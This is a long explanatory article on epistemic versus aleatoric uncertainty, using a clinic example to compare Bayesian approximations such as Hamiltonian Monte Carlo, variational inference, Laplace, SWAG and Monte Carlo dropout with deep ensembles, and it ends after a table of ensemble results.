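# Bayesian and ensemble estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and how to make them understandable to decision-makers

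## What epistemic uncertainty is and what a decision-maker needs to know about it

A predictive model takes the known facts of a case and returns probabilities for its possible outcomes. Those probabilities can fall well short of certainty for two reasons. Cases with the same known facts may still turn out differently, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. It may also be unclear which model is right for cases of this kind, often because the training data included few of them. This is epistemic uncertainty. The two call for different responses, but a single probability does not separate them. Bayesian methods and ensembles try to separate them by comparing the predictions of many plausible models for the same case.

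Suppose a clinic has five models that estimate the probability that a patient has a certain disease, and runs all five on two patients.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patient B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

A doctor who sees only the last column would treat the two patients alike. For A, all five models imply that about half the people with A's record have the disease. If the clinic has no further test that would help, the doctor has to decide whether to treat A at even odds, and a more experienced colleague reading the same record would be no better off. For B, four of the five models give probabilities close to 0 or 1, but they disagree about which. B's record may well contain enough information to settle the question, and a further test or a specialist could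 bring the estimate near 0.05 or near 0.95, so it makes sense to find out more before deciding whether to treat B.

Each of the five models is a member of the set. A member's predictive distribution consists of the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes of a case. When there are only two outcomes, one number is enough, since a probability of 0.05 for disease leaves 0.95 for no disease. Averaging the members' distributions gives another predictive distribution, which is the one most software reports.

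*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of uncertainty by imagining the best possible model for a given set of inputs. Two patients with the same inputs may still have different outcomes under that model, and this variation is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of what the best possible model is. The split depends on which inputs are available. If a clinic buys a new blood test that separates the sick from the healthy among patients whose inputs were previously the same, what used to look like chance becomes something the doctor can learn. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) accordingly calls the split a modelling convention. Whether "epistemic" should simply mean "reducible" remains in dispute. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters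 Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state.

### Why one network's output cannot tell the patients apart

If the clinic had bought only model 3, it would have read 0.5 for both patients and seen no difference between them. With only model 1, it would have read 0.05 for B, who would have looked like the easier case. The general reason, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), is that a learner that predicts from a single hypothesis treats that hypothesis as certain, so any uncertainty its output expresses is aleatoric.

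Even a calibrated probability does not show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that an event happens in about 80% of the cases where the model gave it an 80% chance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone on an X-ray needs a cast. Every scan in the 50% group may be ambiguous, or half may plainly need a cast and half plainly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. Half the scans end in a cast either way, so the model is calibrated in both situations, and no amount of ordinary data, with one label per scan, will distinguish them.

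A second doctor's independent label for each scan would show whether a 50% prediction reflects ambiguous scans or a model's inability to tell clear scans apart. The two doctors' labels would always match on clear scans but only half the time on ambiguous ones. Many medical outcomes happen only once per patient, however, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, so a second label is impossible. The usual substitute is to compare several models. This works only if the models disagree where the data allow different answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of low epistemic uncertainty than it appears. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a calibrated predictor that gives a 50% chance of heads because it cannot distinguish coins with opposite biases. Five models with the same limitation would all give 50%, and the result would look exactly like patient A's.

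A single network's predicted probabilities also don't reliably distinguish ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) trained networks to classify handwritten digits, some clear and some ambiguous, then tested them on pictures of clothing. These pictures were out-of-distribution inputs, meaning cases unlike those in the training data. The paper measured how evenly each network spread its probability over the ten digits, and the values for clothing overlapped heavily with those for ambiguous digits. A random clothing picture scored higher than a random digit about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a poor result for pictures that look so different from digits.

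Patients like B appear in real hospital data. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 neural networks to predict death in hospital from intensive-care records. The networks differed only in the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary starting point of training. Their overall performance was nearly identical. The chance that a network ranked a patient who died above one who survived averaged 0.862 on the test set, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across the networks, and most were well calibrated. Yet for some patients the predicted risk of death varied by as much as 57.5 percentage points between networks. When each network was given its own alarm threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths, the networks agreed on one patient but were deeply split on another. A hospital that used only one of the networks, or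 reported only their average, would not have seen this disagreement.

Random seeds are also one of the smaller reasons that models differ. Barreñada and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into estimation, model and applicability uncertainty. Estimation uncertainty comes from the particular sample of training patients, model uncertainty from the analyst's choice of method and settings, and applicability uncertainty from differences in measurement and between hospitals. To see how much each contributes, they trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. For each patient, they calculated the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates.

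When only the training sample varied, that range averaged 0.22 with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When methods, measurements and hospitals varied as well, it still averaged 0.39 with 10,000 training patients, and reached 0.99 for one patient. At a threshold of 0.1 for recommending surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority on each patient, only slightly fewer than the 12% at the smaller sample size. The larger training sets were generated synthetically from the records of 1,022 real patients, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The researchers expect that they understated the problem, partly because they never varied the six predictors.

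Five models that differ only in their random seeds would therefore show the clinic only part of what is unknown about patient B. But Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can still improve decisions across a population even when another, equally good model would recommend the opposite treatment for some of the same people.

### What different people need from the estimate

A doctor who must decide at once, and can only treat or not treat, does not need to know the spread. In medicine, the therapeutic threshold for this choice is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* credits the idea to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. The expected harm of either choice depends only on the average probability, so a doctor who wants to minimize it needs a reliable average and would treat A and B identically.

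The patients come apart once she can also look for more information. Let any wrong decision cost 1, whether it is a missed disease or a needless treatment. At a probability of 0.5, both choices have an expected cost of 0.5. Now suppose she could learn which of the five models is right, with each equally likely beforehand. For A nothing changes, because all five give 0.5. For B she would follow the right model, at an expected cost of 0.05 if it is one of the four confident ones and 0.5 if it is model 3:

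(4 × 0.05 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.14

The information would save her 0.36 on patient B and nothing on patient A. Decision analysts call this saving the expected value of perfect information. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) describes such a value as the amount a decision-maker would be willing to pay to reduce epistemic uncertainty before acting. A real test or specialist is fallible, so it is worth less than perfect information.

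Wide disagreement between models does not always make more information worth having. Suppose a third patient has predictions of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and a treatment threshold of 0.1. Every model recommends treatment, so learning which is right would not change the decision. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about software agents that can pay for advice. An agent may face an unfamiliar situation with one obviously best action, or a familiar one in which the options are almost equally good. Clinicians have a similar rule, described in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, that a further test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. Whether a disagreement counts as large or small therefore depends on the decision,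 and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the definition of uncertainty itself should start from the decision and its consequences.

Someone who supervises a model instead needs to decide whether to disregard its answer in a particular case. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical military analyst whose software identifies enemy vehicles from camera images. One vehicle appears in a camouflage pattern the enemy has just introduced. If the software reported high epistemic uncertainty, the analyst would know to disregard the classification, even if the software had an excellent record on the old patterns. In a second case, the software misidentifies a vehicle because it learned to rely on camouflage to tell vehicle types apart, and the analyst catches the mistake from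 an explanation of what the software responded to. The scenario is somewhat contrived, by the paper's own description, but it shows that a supervisor cannot rely on an uncertainty estimate to expose every error.

Model developers can use the same estimate to decide which data to collect, since more training cases like patient B would help reduce the uncertainty about B's risk. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* reports conversations with patient groups whose members generally wanted to know how uncertain their own prediction was, so that they could weigh their options. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, thought it "ethically mandatory" to provide this on request. Conversations with a few groups do not establish what most patients want, or that those who want a figure would understand it.

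### Why writers on AI safety ask for readable uncertainty

AI safety researchers want people to know when to stop relying on a system. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the goal as machine learning systems that "know what they don't know". Such a system would be useful where it performs well, and would raise an alarm in time to prevent harm where it doesn't.

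Rudner and Toner stress the problem that conditions change after training. A self-driving car trained on San Francisco's roads has no experience of snow, and nobody can list in advance every unexpected condition it might encounter elsewhere. Ordinary classifiers cannot signal that an input is unfamiliar. For example, a postcode reader shown a squashed bug must still divide its probability among the ten digits. Rudner and Toner also warn that displaying uncertainty can create false confidence, since a model may report high confidence on the kind of input that no one foresaw.

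Hendrycks and Woodside include "interpretable uncertainty" in a list of open research problems published on the Effective Altruism Forum. They compare a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. Operators learn to ignore badly calibrated dials and then miss a real warning. With good calibration, operators can tell when to override the model. Hendrycks and Woodside also apply the idea to models of human values, which should show uncertainty about unresolved moral questions. *Neural uncertainty estimation for alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also calls for error bars on such a model's rating of how good a situation is.

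Hendrycks and Woodside also mention the objection that readable uncertainty helps operators and inspectors but does not directly make the system less hazardous. This is correct, and it also applies to the dials, which prevent accidents only if they are accurate and somebody reads them and responds.

For patient B, several steps come between the models and that response. Someone first has to obtain a set of plausible models, either by updating a prior (an initial probability distribution over models) on the data or by training an ensemble. Both routes involve assumptions about which models count as plausible. A measure then reduces the five predictions to a figure for epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the choice of measure as largely separate from the choice of method, so two clinics with the same five models can report different figures if they use different measures. The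 next step is calibration against observed outcomes, perhaps followed by an explanation of what in B's record makes the predictions differ. The clinic then has to either refer B straight to a specialist or show the result in numbers, words or a picture to the doctor, who has to decide what to do with it.

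## How Bayesian methods turn a prior and data into uncertainty

A Bayesian method starts with a prior over models and reweights it by how well each model predicts the data. The reweighted distribution is the posterior. When only one number is unknown, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the clinic tries a new treatment and wants to know its success rate. It starts with a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It then treats four patients, and three recover.

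If the true rate is θ, the probability of that sequence of three recoveries and one failure is θ³(1 − θ). The prior is flat, so the posterior has the same shape. The area under this curve is 1/20, and a probability density must have an area of 1, so the posterior density is 20θ³(1 − θ). This is a Beta(4, 2) distribution, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If the clinic had treated 400 patients and 300 had recovered, the same steps would give Beta(301, 101), with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

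Three quarters of the patients recover in both trials, but the larger trial rules out many more possible success rates. After four patients, a rate of 0.75 is only about 1.7 times as plausible as a rate of 0.5. With 400 patients, that ratio is raised to the hundredth power, which is about 5 × 10²². The posterior therefore narrows, and its width is the clinic's epistemic uncertainty about the success rate. Aleatoric uncertainty remains, because even a clinic that knew the rate was exactly 0.75 could not tell whether the next patient would recover.

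### From one success rate to a whole network

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there are often millions of them. Each complete setting of the weights, w, is a different model. Bayes' rule for a network trained on data D is

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior is p(w). The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the outcomes in the training data. The denominator, p(D), is called the evidence, and it does the job that 1/20 did for the four patients. To predict the outcome y for a new patient with record x, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all possible networks, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

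p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This predictive integral corresponds to the "Average" column in the clinic's table of five models. Software approximates the integral by drawing several settings of the weights from the posterior and averaging their predictions. Each draw is a member of the ensemble, and the spread of the members' predictions reflects epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody can compute either formula exactly for a realistic network. The evidence is an integral of likelihood times prior over every possible setting of the weights. In the clinic example, that meant integrating a simple polynomial in one dimension, but a network's integral has one dimension for each weight and no formula for the answer. Even with only 100 weights, trying ten values for each would mean checking 10¹⁰⁰ networks. The teaching slides *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* add that drawing samples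 from the posterior is also hard, which makes the predictive integral hard to approximate.

Ordinary training avoids the problem by keeping a single network. The usual training loss with a penalty on large weights equals the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior, up to a constant (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021, *Laplace Redux*). Training therefore searches for the peak of the posterior and ignores the rest of the distribution. The approximations that follow are meant to recover some of the rest.

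### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The evidence is the same for every setting of the weights, so it cancels in the ratio of two settings' posterior probabilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods rely on this. They build a chain of weight settings, each depending on the one before, whose members eventually follow the posterior. According to *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), the methods most relevant to Bayesian posteriors need only a function proportional to the posterior, such as the likelihood times the prior.

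Hamiltonian Monte Carlo borrows its moves from physics. It treats the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior as the height of a landscape, so that plausible weights lie in the valleys. From the current setting, the program

1. draws a random momentum, like a push to a ball in a random direction;
2. simulates the ball's frictionless path in small steps, using the slope of the landscape at each step;
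3. compares the total energy at the end of the path with the energy at the start, and accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(start energy − end energy));
4. records the new setting, or the old one again if it rejected the move, and starts over.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so the program would accept every move. The third step corrects for the errors that come from simulating the path in finite steps. The program outputs a list of weight settings, and the engineer discards the early ones, recorded before the chain settled down.

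The engineer also has to choose the step size and the length of the path. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that poor choices either leave successive samples highly correlated or cause too many rejections, and that larger networks are more sensitive to these choices. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 12.5% as the step size rose from 0.00001 to 0.0005. A popular variant, the No-U-Turn Sampler, adjusts these settings automatically. *Unveiling the Power of Uncertainty* (2025) used it to estimate the ages of stars, accepting longer running times to sample from the posterior itself.

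The main worry is that a chain will never reach a region holding much of the posterior probability, since no test can rule this out. Izmailov and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing separate chains. They used a standard ratio of the variance across all chains to the variance within single chains, where 1 means that the chains look alike. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on a set of test photographs, but very large for some individual weights. The chains had evidently found different weights that made similar predictions. The difference in weights matters little to a doctor, who uses only the predictions.

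### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The engineer chooses a family of simple distributions over the weights, and the computer searches for the distribution q in that family that is closest to the posterior. The common "mean-field" version gives each weight its own bell curve, or Gaussian, independent of all the others. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q / posterior) over weights drawn from q. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior gives

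KL(q, posterior) = average under q of −log p(D | w) + KL(q, prior) + log p(D)

The last term is now just the intractable evidence, which does not depend on q, so dropping it does not change which q is best. The sum of the other two terms is smaller when networks drawn from q fit the data well and when q stays close to the prior. To minimize this sum, the program repeatedly draws each weight as μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and adjusts μ and σ by ordinary gradient descent. This produces a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, from which the program can draw as many members as the clinic wants. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such a simple approximation greatly reduces the computation needed for Bayesian inference.

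Treating weights as independent can make the estimated uncertainty too small. Suppose the training data determine the sum of two weights fairly well but hardly constrain their difference. In the posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.9. The closest pair of independent Gaussians has standard deviations of only 0.44. For a new patient whose predicted value depends on the difference between the weights, the posterior standard deviation of that value is 1.95, but the approximation gives 0.62. The approximation therefore gives less than a third of the posterior standard deviation for the kind of patient about whom the data were least informative.

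A single Gaussian also covers only one peak of a posterior that may have many. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers have found variational methods hard to train on large networks.

### The Laplace approximation

An engineer can apply the Laplace approximation to a network that is already trained. The method takes the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around them. If the loss curves sharply in one direction, small changes to the weights in that direction would fit the data much worse, so the posterior must be narrow there. The method then approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

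The treatment example shows when this approximation works. After 3 recoveries in 4, the posterior peaks at 0.75, and the curvature there is 3/0.75² + 1/0.25² = 21.3. The approximation is a Gaussian with mean 0.75 and standard deviation √(1/21.3) = 0.22, while the exact posterior has mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.18. The Gaussian also gives a probability of about 12% to success rates above 1, which are impossible. After 300 recoveries in 400, the approximate standard deviation is 0.0217 and the exact one is 0.0216. The method is very accurate when there is plenty of data for each unknown, because the posterior is then close to a Gaussian, but it can be rough when data are scarce, which is when epistemic uncertainty matters most.

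For a network with a million weights, the full Hessian has a trillion entries, so engineers simplify it. A diagonal version ignores all dependence between weights. Another version, KFAC, keeps the dependence within each layer by building a large matrix out of two small ones. The last-layer version, which *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes out formally, takes the least computation of the common choices. Its Gaussian covers only the final layer's weights, while every earlier weight stays at its trained value.

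The earlier layers turn a patient's record into a set of features, and the last layer turns the features into a prediction. If the earlier layers give an unusual patient the same features as a typical one, the last-layer version assigns both the same uncertainty. The full version is also limited, because it still describes only the area around a single peak. Drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the network with them can also give poor predictions, so Daxberger and colleagues recommend replacing the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights. In their experiments, the Laplace approximation was competitive with more popular methods even though it needs little computation.

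### SWAG

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the weights in small steps, each based on a random batch of the data. If the step size stays large, the weights keep moving among settings that fit the data about equally well. SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced, uses these settings to form a rough approximation of the posterior.

The procedure starts from a trained network and continues training at a high, constant learning rate. At regular intervals, the program updates a running average of each weight and of its square, which together give the weight's variance. It also stores the last few deviations from the average to capture how the weights vary together. The result is a Gaussian centred on the average weights. Its covariance is the average of the diagonal matrix of variances and the matrix built from the stored deviations. The program then draws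 ensemble members at random from this Gaussian, as in variational inference.

There is some evidence that the SWAG Gaussian approximates the posterior well locally. When Maddox and colleagues plotted the posterior of a large image classifier along the Gaussian's main directions, the two shapes matched closely. But the theory that inspired the method relies on assumptions that their paper shows to be false for deep networks. How much the weights vary along the training path depends on the learning rate, which the engineer chooses, as well as on the data. The path also stays in one basin of the loss landscape, so the estimate omits networks in other basins that explain the data equally well.

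### Monte Carlo dropout

Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions. The clinic would run patient B's record through the network, say, 50 times, with different units switched off each time. It would then use the average output as the prediction and the variance between runs as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

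Gal and Ghahramani justified this by showing that dropout training amounts to variational inference with an unusual q, in which random columns of each weight matrix are zero. This approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered version of a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities directly to functions. They tested the idea on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. For a date far beyond the data, an ordinary dropout network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout's prediction was also absurd, but it came with a wide margin of uncertainty.

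Researchers dispute whether this spread behaves like a posterior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that copying every training example any number of times does not change the distribution of the network's predictions if the dropout rate and weight penalty stay fixed. The clinic's larger trial, with 300 recoveries in 400, is equivalent to the smaller trial's 3 in 4 copied a hundred times. The Beta posterior's standard deviation shrinks from 0.18 in the smaller trial to 0.02 in the larger one, but dropout with those settings fixed would give the same spread for both.

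Osband and colleagues call their result somewhat contrived, but *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) reached a similar conclusion without copying any data. In a one-layer linear network, the variance depends on the dropout rate and the number of units, but not on the number of data points or their scatter. The variance also grows with the square of the predicted value, so a network of this kind that predicts hospital stays would give twice the standard deviation for a predicted stay of 20 days as for one of 10, however many such stays it had trained on.

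Defenders of dropout reply that the rate should not be fixed, because a network with a fixed rate can reduce the spread only by shrinking its weights, and a network with tiny weights cannot fit the data. In *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017), the network learns its dropout rates during training. The training objective divides the KL penalty by the number of data points, so the penalty counts for less as data accumulate and the best rate falls towards zero. On artificial data, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic spread also shrank.

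In principle, this answers the objection about copied data. Osband and colleagues respond that learned dropout rates come with no guarantee about how quickly the estimate improves or how far it remains from exact Bayesian inference. Gal and colleagues also measured the shrinking spread on test points from the same distribution as the training data, so their experiment does not show whether the spread stays wide for unfamiliar inputs. Tuning remains a burden in practice. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that the right rate varies by layer, dataset and amount of data. It also notes that predictions from different dropout runs tend to be correlated, which makes the ensemble less diverse.

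### How far the cheap approximations are from the posterior

Izmailov and colleagues point out that a method can score well on benchmarks without having found the posterior. To provide a reference for comparison, in 2021 they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, computing every gradient from the full training set of 40,960 images. Three chains produced 720 networks and took computation equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

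They then used two measures to compare the reference with methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods rank the same category first. Total variation is how much probability would have to move between categories to turn one method's prediction into the other's, averaged over images. The methods included mean-field variational inference, a deep ensemble of 50 separately trained networks, and stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo, which saves computation by estimating slopes from small batches of data and skipping the accept-or-reject step. The last column of the table gives accuracy on photographs that the researchers had corrupted, for example with noise.

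| Method | Agreement with reference | Total variation from reference | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (one chain against the other two) | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo (closest version) | 92.7% | 0.099 | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
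| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

Even two sets of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains differed from each other by about 7 percentage points of probability per image. Variational inference differed from the reference by almost 14, more than any other method except the single network, and its predictions were also more confident than the reference's. The deep ensemble came closer, although many researchers do not regard ensembles as Bayesian. The table leaves out Laplace, SWAG and dropout. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat the experiment as the standard reference and conclude from it that approximations that take little compute often differ substantially from the posterior.

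Being close to the posterior did not always help. On corrupted images, the reference method was the least accurate in the table, slightly worse than even a single network. But it was somewhat better than the deep ensemble at telling familiar images from those of another dataset. When the unfamiliar images were pictures of house numbers, its predictions were less certain for a random unfamiliar image than for a random familiar one 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. An accurate calculation gives the uncertainty implied by the prior and the network's design, and those can be wrong for the cases at hand.

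Both measures in the comparison also use averaged predictions. A method that needs less computation could therefore match the reference closely and still misjudge epistemic uncertainty, because predictions with the same average can have very different spreads, as they did for patients A and B. For some images, the reference's sampled networks alternated between giving the correct category a probability near 1 and near 0, much as the clinic's models did for patient B.

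In a more recent experiment, *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) examined the spread directly, though only on toy problems. They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle with no data. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler, and a network with Monte Carlo dropout. The first two methods gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. The result was the same in two dimensions, where the dropout network made large errors inside a hole in the data without any increase in its reported uncertainty.

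These tests used a fixed dropout rate of 0.15, so they are evidence against the common way of using dropout but don't cover learned rates. Djupskås and colleagues also retrained the dropout network from different random starting points. The spread of each network's predictions was again nearly constant, but the networks' average predictions differed most where there were no data. Pooling the predictions of several such networks gave intervals that widened in the gap and were much closer to those of the two Bayesian methods.

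## How ensembles estimate uncertainty, and what the estimates cost

The dropout networks that Djupskås and colleagues retrained differed most where there were no data, because each had started from different random weights. A deep ensemble relies on this effect alone. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. To build and use one, an engineer

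1. makes several copies of a network (five by default), each with its own random starting weights;
2. trains each copy separately on the whole training set, in its own random order;
3. averages the copies' predicted probabilities for a new case, with equal weight for every copy;
4. measures how far each copy's prediction lies from that average, as a KL divergence, and adds up the results.

For the clinic's five models, this sum is 0 for patient A and 1.98 for patient B. The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network's expected score is best when it outputs the true probabilities. The usual loss for classifiers is a proper scoring rule.

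When the outcome is a number, such as days in hospital, each network outputs a mean and a variance. If one network predicts 8 days and another 12, each with a variance of 9, the ensemble predicts 10 days with a variance of 13. That variance is the sum of an aleatoric part, 9, which is the average of the networks' variances, and an epistemic part, 4, which is the variance of their means.

Older kinds of ensemble often train each member on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the training cases with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrap sampling made their ensembles worse. Networks usually do better with more data, and the random starts and orderings already made the members differ enough.

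### Why separately trained networks disagree

Training fits every ensemble member to the same data, so their predictions have to agree fairly closely near that data. Far from the data, the loss hardly constrains the members, and their predictions depend on which of many well-fitting solutions each one reached.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether networks trained from different random starts reach different solutions. They trained small networks on photographs of objects and compared their weights and predictions. Networks from different starts had weights almost at right angles and disagreed about many photographs. Versions of a single network saved during training made much more similar predictions. They also found curved paths between two solutions along which the training loss stayed low but the predictions changed. Networks can therefore fit the training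 data equally well and still disagree about new cases.

On unfamiliar inputs, the predictions of separately started networks differed much more than those of networks taken from one training run. Fort and colleagues tested the networks on pictures of house numbers and calculated a divergence that is zero when all networks give the same probabilities. It was 0.384 for five separately started networks and 0.153 for five versions saved during one training run. For networks drawn from Gaussians fitted around one run, much as SWAG does, it was 0.087 or 0.034, depending on the type of Gaussian. The random start also mattered more than the random order of the data.

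Ensemble members sometimes agree even on unfamiliar inputs. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits, the members agreed most about the letter "I", because it looks like a 1, a digit they had all learned.

The design of the model can also prevent ensemble members from disagreeing. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, point out that a linear classifier cannot show high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary. Suppose two such models use a single blood value x and give disease probabilities of 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and 1/(1 + e^(−1.5x)). At x = 1, they give 0.73 and 0.82. At x = 10, both give more than 0.9999, even if no patient in the training data had a value above 2. The training loss of a linear classifier normally has a single lowest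 point, so different random starts would lead to the same model, and an engineer who wants an ensemble has to vary the data instead. Disagreement can also shrink as networks get larger.

### Bayesian averaging or part of a bootstrap

Gillis and Trappenberg trace the Bayesian account of deep ensembles to Wilson and Izmailov, who argued in 2020 that an ensemble approximates the average of predictions over the posterior. Each member lies near a different peak of the posterior, so five members cover regions that a Gaussian around one peak misses. This fits the earlier comparison, in which the deep ensemble came closer to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference than mean-field variational inference did.

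But the procedure doesn't make the number of members near a peak proportional to that peak's posterior probability. Each member ends up wherever its random start leads, and all members count equally. A variant called the anchored ensemble partly fixes this by drawing a random setting of the weights from the prior for each member and penalizing the member for moving away from it. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this recovers the exact posterior only under restrictive conditions.

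Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and gives the best candidate more and more weight as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which can work better when none of them is true.

Under the bootstrap account, uncertainty is how much the prediction would change if the training data had come out differently. Efron's bootstrap, from 1979, simulates new data by resampling or reweighting the existing cases. The clinic could give each patient in its treatment trial a random weight, recalculate the success rate, and repeat this many times. With 300 recoveries in 400 patients, the recalculated rates have a standard deviation of 0.0216, the same as that of the Bayesian posterior. With 3 recoveries in 4, the standard deviation is 0.19 for the recalculated rates and 0.18 for the posterior.

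Jain and Bates proved a similar agreement for mutual information in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). Mutual information is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty and equals the average of the divergences in step 4 above. As data accumulate, the ratio of the bootstrap value to the Bayesian value approaches 1. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability p, both values are close to v / [2p(1 − p)], where v is the variance of the estimated probability. This variance is inversely proportional to the number of training cases. A given variance produces higher mutual information when p is near 0 or 1, because more data could then turn an unsure prediction into a nearly certain one.

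A network retrained on reweighted data changes because both the data and the random seed are new. Jain and Bates separated these two effects by training several networks with different seeds on each reweighted version of the data. Disagreement among networks trained on the same version measures training randomness, and disagreement between the versions' average predictions measures data variability. The two parts add up exactly to the bootstrap's mutual information. An ordinary deep ensemble trains every network on the original data, so it measures only disagreement between seeds.

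They ran the experiment on four classification tasks. For each task, they trained one ensemble on the original data and one on each of several reweighted versions. Three of the tasks used ten reweighted versions and ten networks per ensemble, for a total of 110 networks per task. The fourth, ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, used four of each, for a total of 20 networks. The table gives the average size of data variability and of the ordinary ensemble's estimate, with training randomness set to 1. The last column shows how closely the ranking of test cases by the ordinary ensemble's estimate matches their ranking by training randomness, where 1 is a perfect match.

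| Task | Training cases | Data variability | Ordinary deep ensemble | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles in 4 categories | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

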